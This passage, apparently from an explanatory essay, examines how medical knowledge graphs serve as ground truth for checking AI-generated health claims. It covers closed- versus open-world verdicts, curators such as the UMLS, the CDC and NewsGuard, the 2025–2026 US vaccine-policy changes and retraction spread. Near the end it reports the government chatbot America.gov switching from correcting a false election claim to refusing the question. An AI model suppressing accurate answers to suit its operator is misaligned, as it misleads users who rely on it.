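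Minority views raise the same problem, sometimes for much longer. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Two Australian doctors, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, argued that a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, was responsible, and they eventually won a Nobel Prize. A graph of the accepted medicine of 1983 would have had no link between ulcers and bacteria, and probably no entry for this bacterium. A closed-world checker would have labeled their claim false. FAITH would have labeled it unverifiable, which was a fair description based on the graph alone.

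However, FAITH would also label as unverifiable a claim about a bacterium that the model made up. Unverifiable claims don't count towards the average, so an answer that recommends an invented drug loses no points for it. The open reading protects unrecognized discoveries and fabrications equally, so someone has to look at the evidence to tell them apart.

Hamed, Crimi and colleagues (2024) used both readings in *Fact-Checking Generative AI*. They compared links between diseases and genes in text from ChatGPT with links in a graph they had built from PubMed abstracts. They stated a closed-world assumption, which they said made the work possible. Between 70% and 86% of ChatGPT's links also appeared in the graph. The rest, they wrote, might be "noise or novelties", which the method could not tell apart.

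A year later, Hamed, Crimi and colleagues (2025) took the open reading in *From knowledge generation to knowledge verification*, treating a link missing from the literature as "yet to be verified", neither correct nor incorrect. They checked ChatGPT's associations against abstracts from three periods. Among links between diseases and drugs, 14.3% were missing from the abstracts of 2009–2014 and 9.5% from those of 2020–2024. A closed-world checker using the older abstracts would have rejected some links that it would have accepted using the newer ones. Those links may still be false, because the method counts a link as verified if the disease and the drug often appear in the same abstracts, even if the abstracts report that the drug failed.

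The same experiment shows that a claim can seem missing because of its wording. Only 61% of ChatGPT's symptom terms matched the standard vocabulary, even with synonyms. ChatGPT often used everyday phrases, such as "sad mood" where the vocabulary has "depression". A closed reading would treat a claim as false just because its everyday wording had not been matched.

### How many sound passages the closed reading flags

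The harm done by the closed reading depends on coverage. Alber and colleagues ran their program with two graphs, BIOS and the UMLS. The first three rows below show the precision, recall and accuracy they reported for whole passages. The other rows are calculated here from those results and scaled to 1,000 passages. The test also used 1,000 passages, according to Hackaday's news report *examining the vulnerability of large language models to data poisoning* (2025).

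| | BIOS | UMLS |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.803 | 0.721 |
| Recall | 0.919 | 0.945 |
| Accuracy | 0.781 | 0.699 |
| Harmful passages flagged | 657 | 676 |
| Harmful passages missed | 58 | 39 |
| Harmless passages flagged | 161 | 262 |
| Harmless passages passed | 124 | 23 |
| Share of harmless passages flagged | 56% | 92% |

The calculation for BIOS goes as follows, with *h* as the unknown share of passages that were harmful.

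1. The program caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, or 0.919*h*, and missed the other 0.081*h*.
2. The passages it caught made up 80.3% of its flags, so it flagged 0.919*h* ÷ 0.803 = 1.1445*h* in all. Subtracting the 0.919*h* that were harmful leaves 0.2255*h* that were harmless.
3. Its mistakes were the harmful passages it missed and the harmless ones it flagged, which add up to 0.3065*h*.
4. An accuracy of 0.781 means that 0.219 of all its verdicts were mistakes. So 0.3065*h* = 0.219, and *h* is about 0.71.
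5. About 71% of the passages were therefore harmful and 29% harmless. The harmless passages it flagged were 0.2255 × 0.71, or about 16% of the total, and 16 out of 29 is roughly 56%.

The same steps with the UMLS figures give a harmful share of just under 72%. This agrees with the earlier result, as it should if the program judged the same passages both times. The figures for two other embedding models also imply about 71%. The row for manual extraction implies that only half of the passages were harmful, so it probably comes from a different sample or contains an error.

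The UMLS result can also be checked against the figures for single triples, which imply that the program flagged about 90% of sound triples when it used the UMLS. This is consistent with Alber and colleagues' remark that the UMLS captured only about 11% of the true, harmless relationships. All this is still inferred from rounded figures, and a count of the labelled passages would be better evidence.

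With the UMLS as its graph, the program flagged 94.5% of harmful passages but also 92% of harmless ones, so a flag was almost no evidence of harm. BIOS had lower recall but was better at distinguishing harmful passages from harmless ones. Even so, a harmful passage was only about 1.6 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one.

In ordinary use, far fewer than 71% of passages would be harmful. Suppose the share is 5% and the program makes errors at the same rates as in the test. Out of 1,000 passages, 50 are harmful. With BIOS, the program flags 46 of these, along with about 536 of the 950 harmless passages. Its precision is therefore about 8% (46 out of 582), compared with 80% in the test. With the UMLS, its precision is 5.1%, compared with 5% if it flagged every passage.

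These error rates may not carry over exactly to modern chatbots, because the tests used text from small experimental models and a chatbot's wording might match the graph better or worse. But the program would have to flag far fewer harmless passages for most of its flags to be right. If 5% of passages were harmful and recall stayed the same, it could flag no more than about 5% of the harmless ones.

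### Why the UMLS still worked for FAITH

Zhou and colleagues got useful results from a graph even though it performed very badly here. Alber and colleagues complain that the links in the UMLS don't even lead from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. A program that looks up exact triples marks a claim false whenever its triple is missing, so it fails when the graph has many such gaps.

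Because FAITH searches for paths, a gap in the knowledge base lowers a true claim's score but does not automatically make it count as false. Zhou and colleagues describe medical graphs as densely connected, which is hard to reconcile with the appendicitis example. The two teams may have used different releases of the UMLS, or different sets of relations from it.

Gaps also mattered less in FAITH's main tests, because these compared answers and models with each other. If missing links lower all the scores by similar amounts, the ranking stays the same. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the UMLS with two other medical graphs, performance changed but the models stayed in the same order. A program that must give a verdict on each passage can't rely on such comparisons, so gaps affect it more.

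Path search makes a sparse graph more usable, but it doesn't supply the missing knowledge. Wittenborg, Stocker and colleagues reached a similar view in *Computational Fact-Checking of Online Discourse* (2025), when they built a checker for news about climate change. Its ground truth was the headline statements from the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which are few and leave out most of what climate scientists know. Their design looks first for an exact match and then for a path, which they would treat only as an indication. Of the versions they tried, only the one based on matches was reliable enough to use for scoring.

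### The judge that had to answer "False"

A language model that judges claims has no list of entries, but its instructions can still impose a closed reading. For example, the GPT-4 judge that Alber and colleagues used for comparison could answer only "true" or "False", and it had to choose "False" for anything still under debate or not definitively covered in its training.

This instruction makes the judge reject both sides of a dispute. For example, it should answer "False" both to the claim that vitamin D prevents respiratory infections and to the claim that it doesn't, which is a contradiction if the verdicts are taken literally. It could also reject both US and English advice on breast screening, since experts still debate the right age to start. The look-up program instead gives the sceptics' answer whenever the graph has no entry for a disputed treatment.

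The instruction was reasonable for a comparison, because the graph program also returns "false" for anything it cannot find, and a judge that could answer "unknown" would have been doing a different task. But "false" here means only "not established", and a legitimate dissenter's claims will nearly always get that verdict, however good the evidence.

A designer today could give more precise instructions, though not every model would follow them. Belardinelli and colleagues gave six models 320 short scenarios, each under the open, closed and local readings, keeping the facts the same. In 192 of the scenarios the correct answer depended on the reading, and a model got credit only if it answered all three versions correctly. Llama 4 Maverick did so in 99.3% of those scenarios, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 77.4% and Llama 4 Scout in 18.2%. Several models made most of their mistakes under the local reading,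 where they answered "unknown" despite instructions that the relevant list was complete. A designer would therefore need to test whether a judge follows instructions about when absence should count against a claim.

### The case for strictness

The best defence of the closed reading is that missing a false claim can do far more harm than flagging a true one. In a clinic, a needless flag may waste a few minutes of a doctor's time, while a missed falsehood about a dose could kill a patient. Medicine already puts the burden of proof on the person making the claim. A manufacturer has to show that a drug works before regulators will license it. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) take the same position on scientific claims in general, and hold that a checker should accept a claim only if the evidence supports every part of it.

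Alber and colleagues had a further reason to be strict, because they were trying to catch planted falsehoods. Someone planting a falsehood can invent a treatment that no curator has thought to deny. The graph would neither contain nor contradict the claim, so an open-world checker would label it "unknown", along with every other claim the graph lacks.

These are good reasons not to rely on an unlisted claim, but they don't justify calling it false. The label "not established" would give the doctor the same warning without asserting that tirzepatide fails to treat sleep apnoea. Weighing the few minutes a flag takes to check against the harm of a missed passage also assumes that flagged passages are more likely to be harmful than unflagged ones. If 5% of passages were harmful, the program would raise about 12 needless flags with BIOS for every harmful passage it caught, and those minutes would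 add up, while with the UMLS the doctor might as well check every passage.

Stricter instructions do not make a checker better at telling true from false. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a series of prompts that ranged from an open reading to a closed one. Under stricter prompts, the model rejected more false claims but also more sound ones. With no special prompt, Gemini accepted 86% of sound claims about clinical trials and rejected 74% of false ones whose errors were hard to spot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 76% and rejected 86%. Gemini's results under the different prompts lay on a single trade-off curve, and Claude's lay on the same curve, so the two models differed mostly in how cautious they were. A graph-based checker can make the same trade by changing how it treats missing entries. To make fewer errors of both kinds, it needs a graph that contains more true claims.

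## Who maintains the ground truth

Whether a knowledge base gains true claims and loses false ones depends on its curator. The table compares seven curators of medical facts.

| Curator | Who decides | Grounds for an entry | Who pays | What someone who spots an error can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMLS | Editors at the US National Library of Medicine, and the owners of its source vocabularies | A source vocabulary contains it | US taxpayers | Write to the library, or to the source's owner |
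| World Health Organization (WHO), classification of diseases | WHO staff and expert committees, with member states adopting each major version | Committees review a proposal | Member states and donors | Submit a proposal on a public website |
| US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), vaccine advice | The agency's director, after a vote by outside advisers | The advisers review the evidence | US taxpayers | File a correction request, lobby the advisers or sue |
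| BIOS | Software, with settings its developers chose | The software finds it in journal text | Research funders | Tell the developers, or fix one's own copy |
| Wikipedia and Wikidata | Volunteers | A published source supports it | Donors | Edit the page |
| FactCheck.org and similar groups | Journalists and their editors | Reporters weigh documents and interview experts | Foundations, donors and some technology companies | Write to the editors |
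| NewsGuard | The company's analysts | A claim is spreading and the analysts find it false | Customers and investors | Complain to the company |

### Public agencies

The National Library of Medicine has run the UMLS since 1986 but leaves most medical questions to others. Its editors decide whether two terms mean the same thing, but they copy the relationships between concepts from the source vocabularies. For example, many of the links between drugs and the conditions they may treat come from a vocabulary that the US Department of Veterans Affairs maintains. If two vocabularies give different relationships between the same concepts, the library keeps both and records the source of each.

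This policy is sensible for a thesaurus, whose users mostly want to translate between vocabularies, but it is less helpful for fact-checking. A checker that accepts any path between two concepts will miss the disagreement unless its designer makes it read the source labels. The library also publishes new editions only twice a year, so an entry can be months behind its source. Defenders of the UMLS point to its breadth and decades of careful work on synonyms. The developers of BIOS object that manual curation is too slow and expensive to keep up with research.

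The WHO maintains the International Classification of Diseases, which doctors and statisticians worldwide use to record illnesses and causes of death. Anyone who registers can propose a change online, and expert committees review the proposals. The current edition, which member states adopted in 2019, includes a chapter of diagnoses from traditional medicine, such as "liver qi stagnation pattern". Critics complained that including these diagnoses would lend them scientific credibility. The WHO replied that the chapter lets health systems count how often practitioners make such diagnoses, and does not endorse them. That is true for statisticians, who can use the entries without believing in qi, but a checker that treats every entry as a fact would also treat these diagnoses as facts.

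Some of the WHO's critics also object to its funding, most of which comes from voluntary contributions that donors can earmark for causes they favour. The United States, long one of its largest funders, left the organisation in January 2026.

The CDC differs from both because it issues advice, and its advice on vaccines has legal effects. Insurers have to cover the vaccines it recommends, and many states refer to its schedule in their own rules. A panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, reviews the evidence on each vaccine and votes, and the CDC's director then accepts or rejects the panel's recommendation. The US health secretary, a political appointee, chooses the panel's members.

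A person affected by incorrect information from a federal agency can ask for a correction under the Data Quality Act of 2000. But the agency itself rules on the request, and courts have generally declined to review its decision.

For a long time few people paid attention to these arrangements, because doctors trusted the result. In *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026), the Massachusetts paediatrician John Snyder says that for 30 years he went to the CDC for current research and sent worried parents to its website. He now calls it "a completely unreputable source". The public has doubts too. In a March 2026 poll by KFF, a health research organisation, 46% of US adults were confident that federal health agencies would ensure the safety and effectiveness of vaccines, 38% that they would base decisions on science, and 34% that they would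 act independently. Fewer than half of Democrats, independents and Republicans alike were confident on either of the last two points.

### Software that reads journals

A team led by researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote the programs that build BIOS. These programs find medical terms in journal text, group the synonyms and extract the relations between them, so nobody on the team decides individual facts such as whether aspirin treats headaches. The team's judgement still affects the contents through the choice of text, the training of the programs and the confidence threshold for recording a relation.

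This method is fast and cheap, and the resulting graph can include topics that no committee has covered yet. It also involves no political appointees. BIOS worked better than the UMLS in Alber and colleagues' checker, although neither worked well.

The software records what papers state, and papers can be wrong. A committee would normally ask how large a trial was and whether anyone had repeated it. A program that extracts relations may give a small, flawed study the same weight as a large trial, unless its developers have designed it to weigh them differently. Corrections are also harder to make permanent. If a user reports a bad triple and the developers delete it, the software may extract it again from the same paper when they build the next version.

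Such a graph is also open to manipulation by anyone who can get a paper published, because the curator has in effect handed its decisions to authors and journal editors. This is reasonable if peer review is working well.

### Volunteers

Wikidata is a knowledge graph that anyone can edit and that can hold conflicting statements. Its sister project, Wikipedia, is a prose encyclopedia, but developers often build knowledge graphs from it. Both depend on the Wikimedia Foundation, a charity funded mostly by small donations.

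English-language Wikipedia has a special sourcing rule for medicine. Editors should support medical claims with research reviews, guidelines from major medical bodies or standard textbooks, preferably from the past five years or so, and should generally avoid citing a single new study, even a good one. Volunteers wrote this rule and enforce it by removing text that breaks it. When they disagree, they argue on a public discussion page, and the page's history preserves every earlier version.

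The rule is deliberately slow. It would have kept Marshall and Warren's bacterium from being listed as the established cause of ulcers until reviewers and medical bodies accepted it, but it also keeps out many findings that later studies fail to repeat. In 2014, supporters of "energy" therapies petitioned Wikipedia for more favorable coverage. Jimmy Wales, its co-founder, replied that Wikipedia would cover their work properly once they could get it published in respectable scientific journals. Dissenters at least know from his answer what would change the entry.

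Critics of Wikipedia make two separate complaints, that its articles contain errors and that they are biased. Hasty and colleagues (2014) compared the articles on ten of the costliest medical conditions in the US with peer-reviewed research and reported errors in nine of them. The sample was small, and Wikipedia's medical editors disputed some of the errors. Co-founder Larry Sanger has argued for years that Wikipedia favours establishment and left-leaning views, and in 2025 Republicans in Congress opened an inquiry into organised efforts to slant its articles.

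Anyone can inspect Wikipedia's editing process, but it favours people with time and patience. An expert who corrects an article once may lose a dispute to an amateur who comes back every day. Wikidata has fewer people watching each entry and no medical rule as strict as Wikipedia's, so a designer who chooses it for its convenient format gives up some of Wikipedia's protection.

### Professional fact-checkers

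Fact-checkers work on individual claims, usually ones made by public figures or spreading online. FactCheck.org, a project of the University of Pennsylvania, is typical. Its reporters look up the evidence, consult experts and publish an article with links to their sources. Many fact-checking groups sign a code of principles from the International Fact-Checking Network, which requires them to disclose their funding and methods and to correct mistakes openly. An outside assessor checks whether they comply.

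These groups sometimes contradict government agencies. In *RFK Jr.'s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview* (2026), Yandell, McDonald and colleagues at FactCheck.org disputed a series of statements by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., whose department oversees the CDC. Several of the statements were about autism and vaccination. A knowledge base that used both FactCheck.org and the department as ground truth would therefore contradict itself.

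Critics usually object that fact-checkers choose which claims to examine, so a group could be right every time and still give a slanted picture of who makes false statements. Critics also suspect bias in the verdicts. Lee and colleagues (2023) found little sign that verdicts depend on who is checking. Among 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked, they found only one conflicting verdict after allowing for minor differences in the rating scales. This suggests the verdicts are consistent, but the two groups consult similar experts and could share their mistakes.

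Coverage is a more serious limitation for a checker. A fact-check takes hours or days to write, so fact-checkers can cover only a tiny fraction of a chatbot's medical statements. Their articles are also full of qualifications, and the fairest verdict is often "misleading" or "lacks context", which does not convert neatly into a triple.

### Companies that sell databases of false claims

NewsGuard is a New York company that the journalists Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz founded in 2018. It is best known for scoring the reliability of news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, such as whether a site corrects its errors. It also sells a database of false claims that describes each claim, its common variations and the evidence against it. AI companies can use the database to test models or filter their answers.

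The database lists falsehoods, so it handles missing claims differently from a medical graph. An answer that matches no entry passes. Gaps in the database therefore let falsehoods through, and new findings pass unless an analyst has listed them. False alarms come mainly from bad matches and from entries that turn out to be true. For a designer who worries about suppressing dissent, this is better than treating every missing claim as false, although the company still decides which claims to list.

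NewsGuard contacts a site before publishing a poor rating, and it publishes its corrections. In 2021 it revised its descriptions of a number of sites after treating the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory as more thoroughly refuted than it was. Its defenders cite this openness and point out that some conservative sites score better than liberal rivals. Conservative critics reply that the ratings still favour mainstream outlets overall, and that a low score can drive away a site's advertisers. NewsGuard also has a commercial conflict of interest, because it regularly tests chatbots against its own list and sells a remedy for the problem it is measuring. In August 2025 it reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. The conflict of interest is a good reason for someone else to repeat the test, though it does not make the figures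 wrong.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has taken up the conservative complaint. In May 2025 it demanded a large number of documents from NewsGuard while investigating whether advertisers had colluded to boycott certain media. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has accused NewsGuard of helping to organise such boycotts. Later that year the FTC allowed the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic to merge, on conditions that restrict the merged company's use of services that rate the reliability of news. Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a poor NewsGuard rating, had asked for tighter wording.

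NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026. It argued that its ratings are speech, that the investigation was retaliation for them, and that the merger conditions amounted to a government blacklist. It asked a federal court in Washington to block the demand for documents and the merger conditions. In August 2025, a judge in the same court had halted the FTC's demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, after finding that it was probably retaliation. That ruling was preliminary and did not involve a merger.

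If advertisers did agree to withhold money from certain outlets, competition law could apply, whatever one thinks of the ratings. But an investigation can damage a small company even if it finds nothing. A private curator doesn't answer to a health secretary, but it depends on customers whom a government can pressure, so its independence from government is also a matter of degree.

### The CDC's vaccine advice, 2025 to 2026

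The CDC is the clearest recent example of a curator that changed its entries after its leadership changed. On 9 June 2025 Kennedy, who had campaigned against vaccines for years before he became health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory panel. Two days later he named eight replacements, some of whom, Brown reports, were prominent vaccine sceptics.

Kennedy's stated reason was that conflicts of interest had made the old panel a rubber stamp for new vaccines. Conflicts had once been common, but a study published that August found that the share of members reporting one had fallen from about 40% in 2000 to about 5% in 2024. The old panel also made members with a conflict abstain from the relevant votes. If the aim was to restore trust, replacing everyone at once was risky, because Kennedy had now chosen every member.

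In November 2025 the CDC rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism. The page had said that studies showed no link, but the new version said that "vaccines do not cause autism" was not an evidence-based claim. *Kennedy Violates Agreement On CDC Vaccine Guidance, Putting Millions At Risk* (2025), a report from the liberal news site National Memo, said the change stunned scientists at the agency. The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed with an asterisk, and a footnote explained that the CDC had kept it because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the chair of the Senate health committee, whose support Kennedy had needed to be confirmed as health secretary. For a while the heading contradicted the text below it, and a program extracting triples from the page could have recorded either claim.

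On 5 December 2025 the new panel voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B shot for all newborns. If the mother had tested negative for the virus, the parents would decide with a doctor. Nearly two weeks later, KFF (2025) found that online discussion of vaccine schedules and parental choice was still higher than usual. The CDC adopted the panel's advice that month. On 5 January 2026 it cut the number of diseases against which it recommends vaccinating every child from 17 to 11. It moved several vaccines, including those against flu, rotavirus and hepatitis A, to narrower categories, such as children at high risk or families who choose them after talking to a doctor.

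Officials justified the January change by comparing the US with other rich countries, especially Denmark, which recommends fewer vaccines. The comparison is legitimate, because countries weigh the same evidence differently. But Denmark has a small population and universal health care, and screens nearly all pregnant women for hepatitis B, so a schedule that works there may leave more children unprotected in the US.

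Other institutions had already begun to publish their own advice. California, Oregon and Washington formed an alliance in September 2025 to issue joint vaccine recommendations, and Hawaii joined them. The alliance's members objected to the CDC's new childhood schedule within days. In late January the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for US paediatricians, published a schedule that still recommended routine protection against 18 diseases. More than 20 states announced that they would not follow the CDC's new schedule. Brown describes how some paediatricians now write their own material for families.

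The academy and other medical groups had sued Kennedy in July 2025. On 16 March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Boston, ruled largely in their favour at a preliminary stage. He blocked most of Kennedy's appointees from serving on the panel and suspended its votes and the January schedule. His main grounds were procedural, so he did not have to decide whether any vaccine was safe. The law requires a fairly balanced panel and a reasoned process, and in his view the government had probably provided neither.

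The administration appealed and kept going in the meantime. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that by mid-August President Trump had issued a new order on childhood vaccines, which he publicly blamed for a rise in autism. In September the advocacy group Voices for Vaccines reported that he had proposed splitting each vaccine into five smaller doses. The group objected that manufacturers already run trials to find the lowest dose that works, so a smaller one might not make a child immune (summarised in *Media Monitor*, 2026).

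The lawsuits were still going in October 2026. On 5 October, New York and Vermont joined more than a dozen states in a separate case against the vaccine changes. The next day, government lawyers argued before a federal appeals panel that the lower court was wrong to block Kennedy's appointees. A digest of vaccine news by Viral Truths reports both events, along with a letter that 31 members of Congress sent to the CDC's director that week about the schedule and the agency's response to measles.

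A knowledge base entry such as (CDC, recommends, hepatitis B vaccine for all newborns) would have been true for decades before becoming false in December 2025. In March 2026 a court suspended the vote behind the change, and the appeal could reverse that decision. A checker that uses the UMLS, or any other source released twice a year, could easily be out of date. Whether newborns should get the vaccine is a separate question from what the CDC recommends, and neither the vote nor the court order changed the evidence on it.

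### What the research on vaccines and autism shows

The modern fear began in 1998, when the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues described 12 children in *The Lancet* and suggested a connection between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism. The journal retracted the paper in 2010, after investigators found serious misconduct. Much larger studies have since found no connection.

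One of the best studies followed 657,461 children born in Denmark between 1999 and 2010, of whom 6,517 received an autism diagnosis. Children who had the MMR vaccine were diagnosed at 0.93 times the rate of those who had not, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02. The interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. It includes 1, which would mean no difference. Its upper end is a 2% increase, which would mean roughly 2 extra cases per 10,000 children, since about 1% of the children had a diagnosis. The researchers also found no increase among children with autistic siblings, who have a higher risk to begin with.

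Other research has also found no link between vaccines and autism. Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) quotes a statement by Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, who counts more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries. A 2025 WHO review also found no link. Another Danish study, of 1.2 million children, examined the aluminium salts in many infant vaccines and found no higher rate of autism among children who had received more of them. Some studies of brain tissue suggest that autism begins before birth. *Media Monitor* cites this as further evidence, although it could not by itself rule out a later influence in some children.

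The CDC justified its new wording by writing that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines cause autism, and that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. It also invoked the Data Quality Act and announced an assessment of the causes of autism. A spokesman for the health department told Axios that the update reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science".

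The first of these has some merit. No study can exclude every effect, however small or rare, and researchers have studied some vaccines much more than others. Most of the work concerns MMR and thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, rejected a link between MMR and autism but judged the evidence on the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine inadequate to decide either way. A careful curator could have written that studies have found no link and that the evidence is strongest for MMR.

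The CDC's standard is much stricter than that, and nobody could apply it consistently. Techdirt, in an openly hostile post, points out that scientists have not ruled out turtles as a cause of autism either. If failing to rule out a cause were enough reason to withdraw a negative statement, a health agency could never tell the public that anything is safe. The claim that authorities ignored studies supporting a link is also weak, because reviewers have examined the best-known ones and found serious flaws in their methods. Seitz and Armour report that, by August 2026, Kennedy's own research, conducted behind closed doors, had not yet found evidence linking vaccines to autism.

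The institutions disagree, but the evidence is not evenly divided. A checker that recognises disputes by comparing official positions would mark "vaccines do not cause autism" as disputed from November 2025 onwards, though no important new study had appeared that month. A checker that used the CDC page alone as ground truth would do worse, since it could mark a model wrong for reporting the research correctly. A program that only compares the old entry with the new one cannot tell a political change from a scientific one, so a curator has to look at the evidence that came with the change.

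### America.gov

On 29 September 2026 the US government launched America.gov, a chatbot that the White House promised would provide "simple answers only from official government sources". Joe Gebbia, the Airbnb co-founder who led the project, said developers built it with help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. President Trump presented it as a single way into every federal service, but Legum (2026) notes in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that it could only answer questions at launch. An executive order Trump signed that day told agencies to help connect their services later.

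On the same day, Kennedy told a summit of his "Make America Healthy Again" movement that AI would free Americans from "medical tyranny" by letting them check their doctors' advice, and that officials could never again dominate people by telling them to trust the experts. In *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts* (Perrone, 2026), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel said Kennedy had misunderstood the technology, because AI draws on the medical literature and so gives people medical expertise. A spokeswoman for Kennedy's department answered that Emanuel had described "one narrow use" of AI, and that Kennedy wants people to use it to understand and question their own health data.

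Emanuel's point holds fairly well for a general chatbot, which is trained on a huge range of medical writing, but less well for one that its makers restrict to government sources. If those sources include the CDC's page on autism, the chatbot may repeat the page's claims even though the underlying model was trained on the studies that contradict them. Users would then still be trusting officials through the chatbot.

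Céline Gounder, a doctor and medical correspondent for CBS News, asked America.gov 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics. *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (2026) reports that it got some right and others wrong. Its health answers cited agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC. One would expect mixed results from such a source. Most federal health information predates the recent changes and is still sound, so a user who asks about blood pressure, for example, has little reason to worry. The risk is concentrated in the topics that the administration has rewritten, and users can't tell which those are from a citation to an official page. The test was also limited to one doctor's questions in the first day or so of the service, and the chatbot's answers on another subject soon changed.

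On its first day, the US government's America.gov chatbot contradicted the president's false claim that he won the 2020 election. When asked whether there had been widespread fraud, it replied that official assessments had found none on a scale that changed the outcome. The next day it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." The news agency AFP, which reported the change in *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026), wrote that it was unclear whether the administration had adjusted the chatbot to stop it from correcting the president. The White House told US media only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate and reliable information.

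Legum calls the change censorship. That may be right, and the timing is suspicious, because Democratic politicians had spent the previous day sharing the chatbot's answers. But Lotz (*Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, 2026) found that some users were still getting answers on 30 September while others got refusals. A new instruction that had reached only some users would produce this pattern, but a general rule against political topics that the model applied unevenly, or ordinary variation in its answers, might also produce it. The chatbot also kept contradicting Trump on other matters that day. It rejected his claim that inflation under President Biden was the worst ever, citing price data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

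Whatever the cause, the official records on the 2020 election had not changed overnight. A chatbot's operator can stop it from using an entry without changing the entry, and someone who inspected only the knowledge base would find nothing wrong. Anyone could compare the old and new versions of the text the CDC rewrote, but users normally can't see the instructions given to a chatbot, so they learn of a change only if somebody happens to ask the same question twice.

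## How stale and disputed entries spread

When a curator corrects an entry, only that curator's knowledge base changes. Other people may have copied the entry years earlier into their own graphs, checkers and training data, and each copy stays uncorrected until somebody updates it.

### From a trial to a trained model

Advice about aspirin for healthy people is a good example. In the Physicians' Health Study, a trial of about 22,000 male American doctors published in 1989, those who took aspirin every other day had 44% fewer heart attacks. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force encouraged men aged 45 to 79 to take it if the expected benefit outweighed the risk of bleeding. In a 2018 trial of about 19,000 healthy older people, aspirin did not significantly reduce cardiovascular disease, and it increased the risk of serious bleeding. In 2022 the task force advised people aged 60 and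 over not to start taking aspirin to prevent a first heart attack. Doctors still recommend it to most people who have already had one.

Suppose a knowledge graph acquired the triple (aspirin, may prevent, heart attack) before the advice on aspirin changed in 2022. The advice changed only for healthy people, whom the triple doesn't mention. The triple is still true of people who have had a heart attack, so the curator has no obvious reason to delete it. If a healthy 70-year-old asks a model about starting aspirin and the model correctly advises against it, a look-up checker could match that advice to the triple and flag the advice as wrong.

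Even the famous aspirin trials took four years to change the task force's advice. Corrections to bad research spread less well. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) traced 1,330 retracted clinical trials and found 847 systematic reviews (studies that gather all the trials on a question) that had included them in their calculations. Without the retracted trials, the pooled result changed direction in 8.4% of the calculations and gained or lost statistical significance in 16.0%. The conclusions of 68 reviews changed substantially, and 157 guideline documents had used evidence from those 68. Some of these guidelines may still give good advice, since a guideline usually draws on several sources. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites a finding that only 5% of systematic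 reviews were corrected after a retraction.

Many authors who cite a retracted paper probably don't know it was retracted. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* attributes this to vague notices, inconsistent retraction records across databases, and missing watermarks. In emergency medicine, for example, only 39% of retracted papers had a watermark. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) examined 13,252 passages that cited a paper after its retraction and found that only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction.

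Graphs that software builds from journals take in retracted and weak papers. Saini and Saxena (2022), in *Predatory Medicine*, found retracted papers in SemMedDB, a database of relations that software extracted from PubMed. They also searched for papers from suspected "predatory" journals, which charge authors and do little or no peer review, and found 47,051 in PubMed and 44,665 in SemMedDB. They traced some of these into four other graphs used by a program that looks for new uses for drugs. The counts show how easily weak papers get in, but they don't measure how many false triples resulted, because a paper in such a journal may be sound.

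Human curators can do better, but only if they check for retractions. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reports that 251 of the 19,281 articles behind one database of genes and diseases, or 1.3%, were retracted, and that the database treated them like any other article. Reactome, a curated database of the chemical reactions in human cells, now uses a program to check its references for retractions. The program found 62 among about 39,800 references, or 0.16%, according to *The Reactome Knowledgebase 2026* (Ragueneau, Gong and colleagues, 2025). The curators then revised 66 reactions and removed 18. Ragueneau and colleagues credit the low numbers to Reactome's long-standing practices of citing a few authoritative papers instead of everything and relying on at least two independent expert views where possible. The two databases cover different fields, so these practices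 may not explain all of the difference in retraction rates.

Stale and disputed entries then spread when they are copied into other databases. PrimeKG, a popular research graph, combines more than 20 medical databases. *Biomedical Knowledge Composition* (2026) describes it as a static snapshot from 2022 with limited information about where its entries came from. According to *ChronoMedKG* (2026), none of its 4.05 million links has a date for the evidence, so a doctor who looks up a treatment can't tell whether the entry reflects a 1995 consensus or a 2024 guideline. Anyone applying a correction would have trouble finding the links it affects.

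Developers also train models on such copies. Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025), in *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, used a graph that one team had filtered out of the UMLS and another had merged with DrugBank, a database of medicines. They had a language model turn chains of links into 24,000 exam-style questions with answers, then trained a model on them. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, used a UMLS-based graph to calculate rewards, the scores a model is trained to increase. A right answer adds 0.1 and a wrong one subtracts 1, while mentioning the concepts on the graph's path adds up to 1.5.

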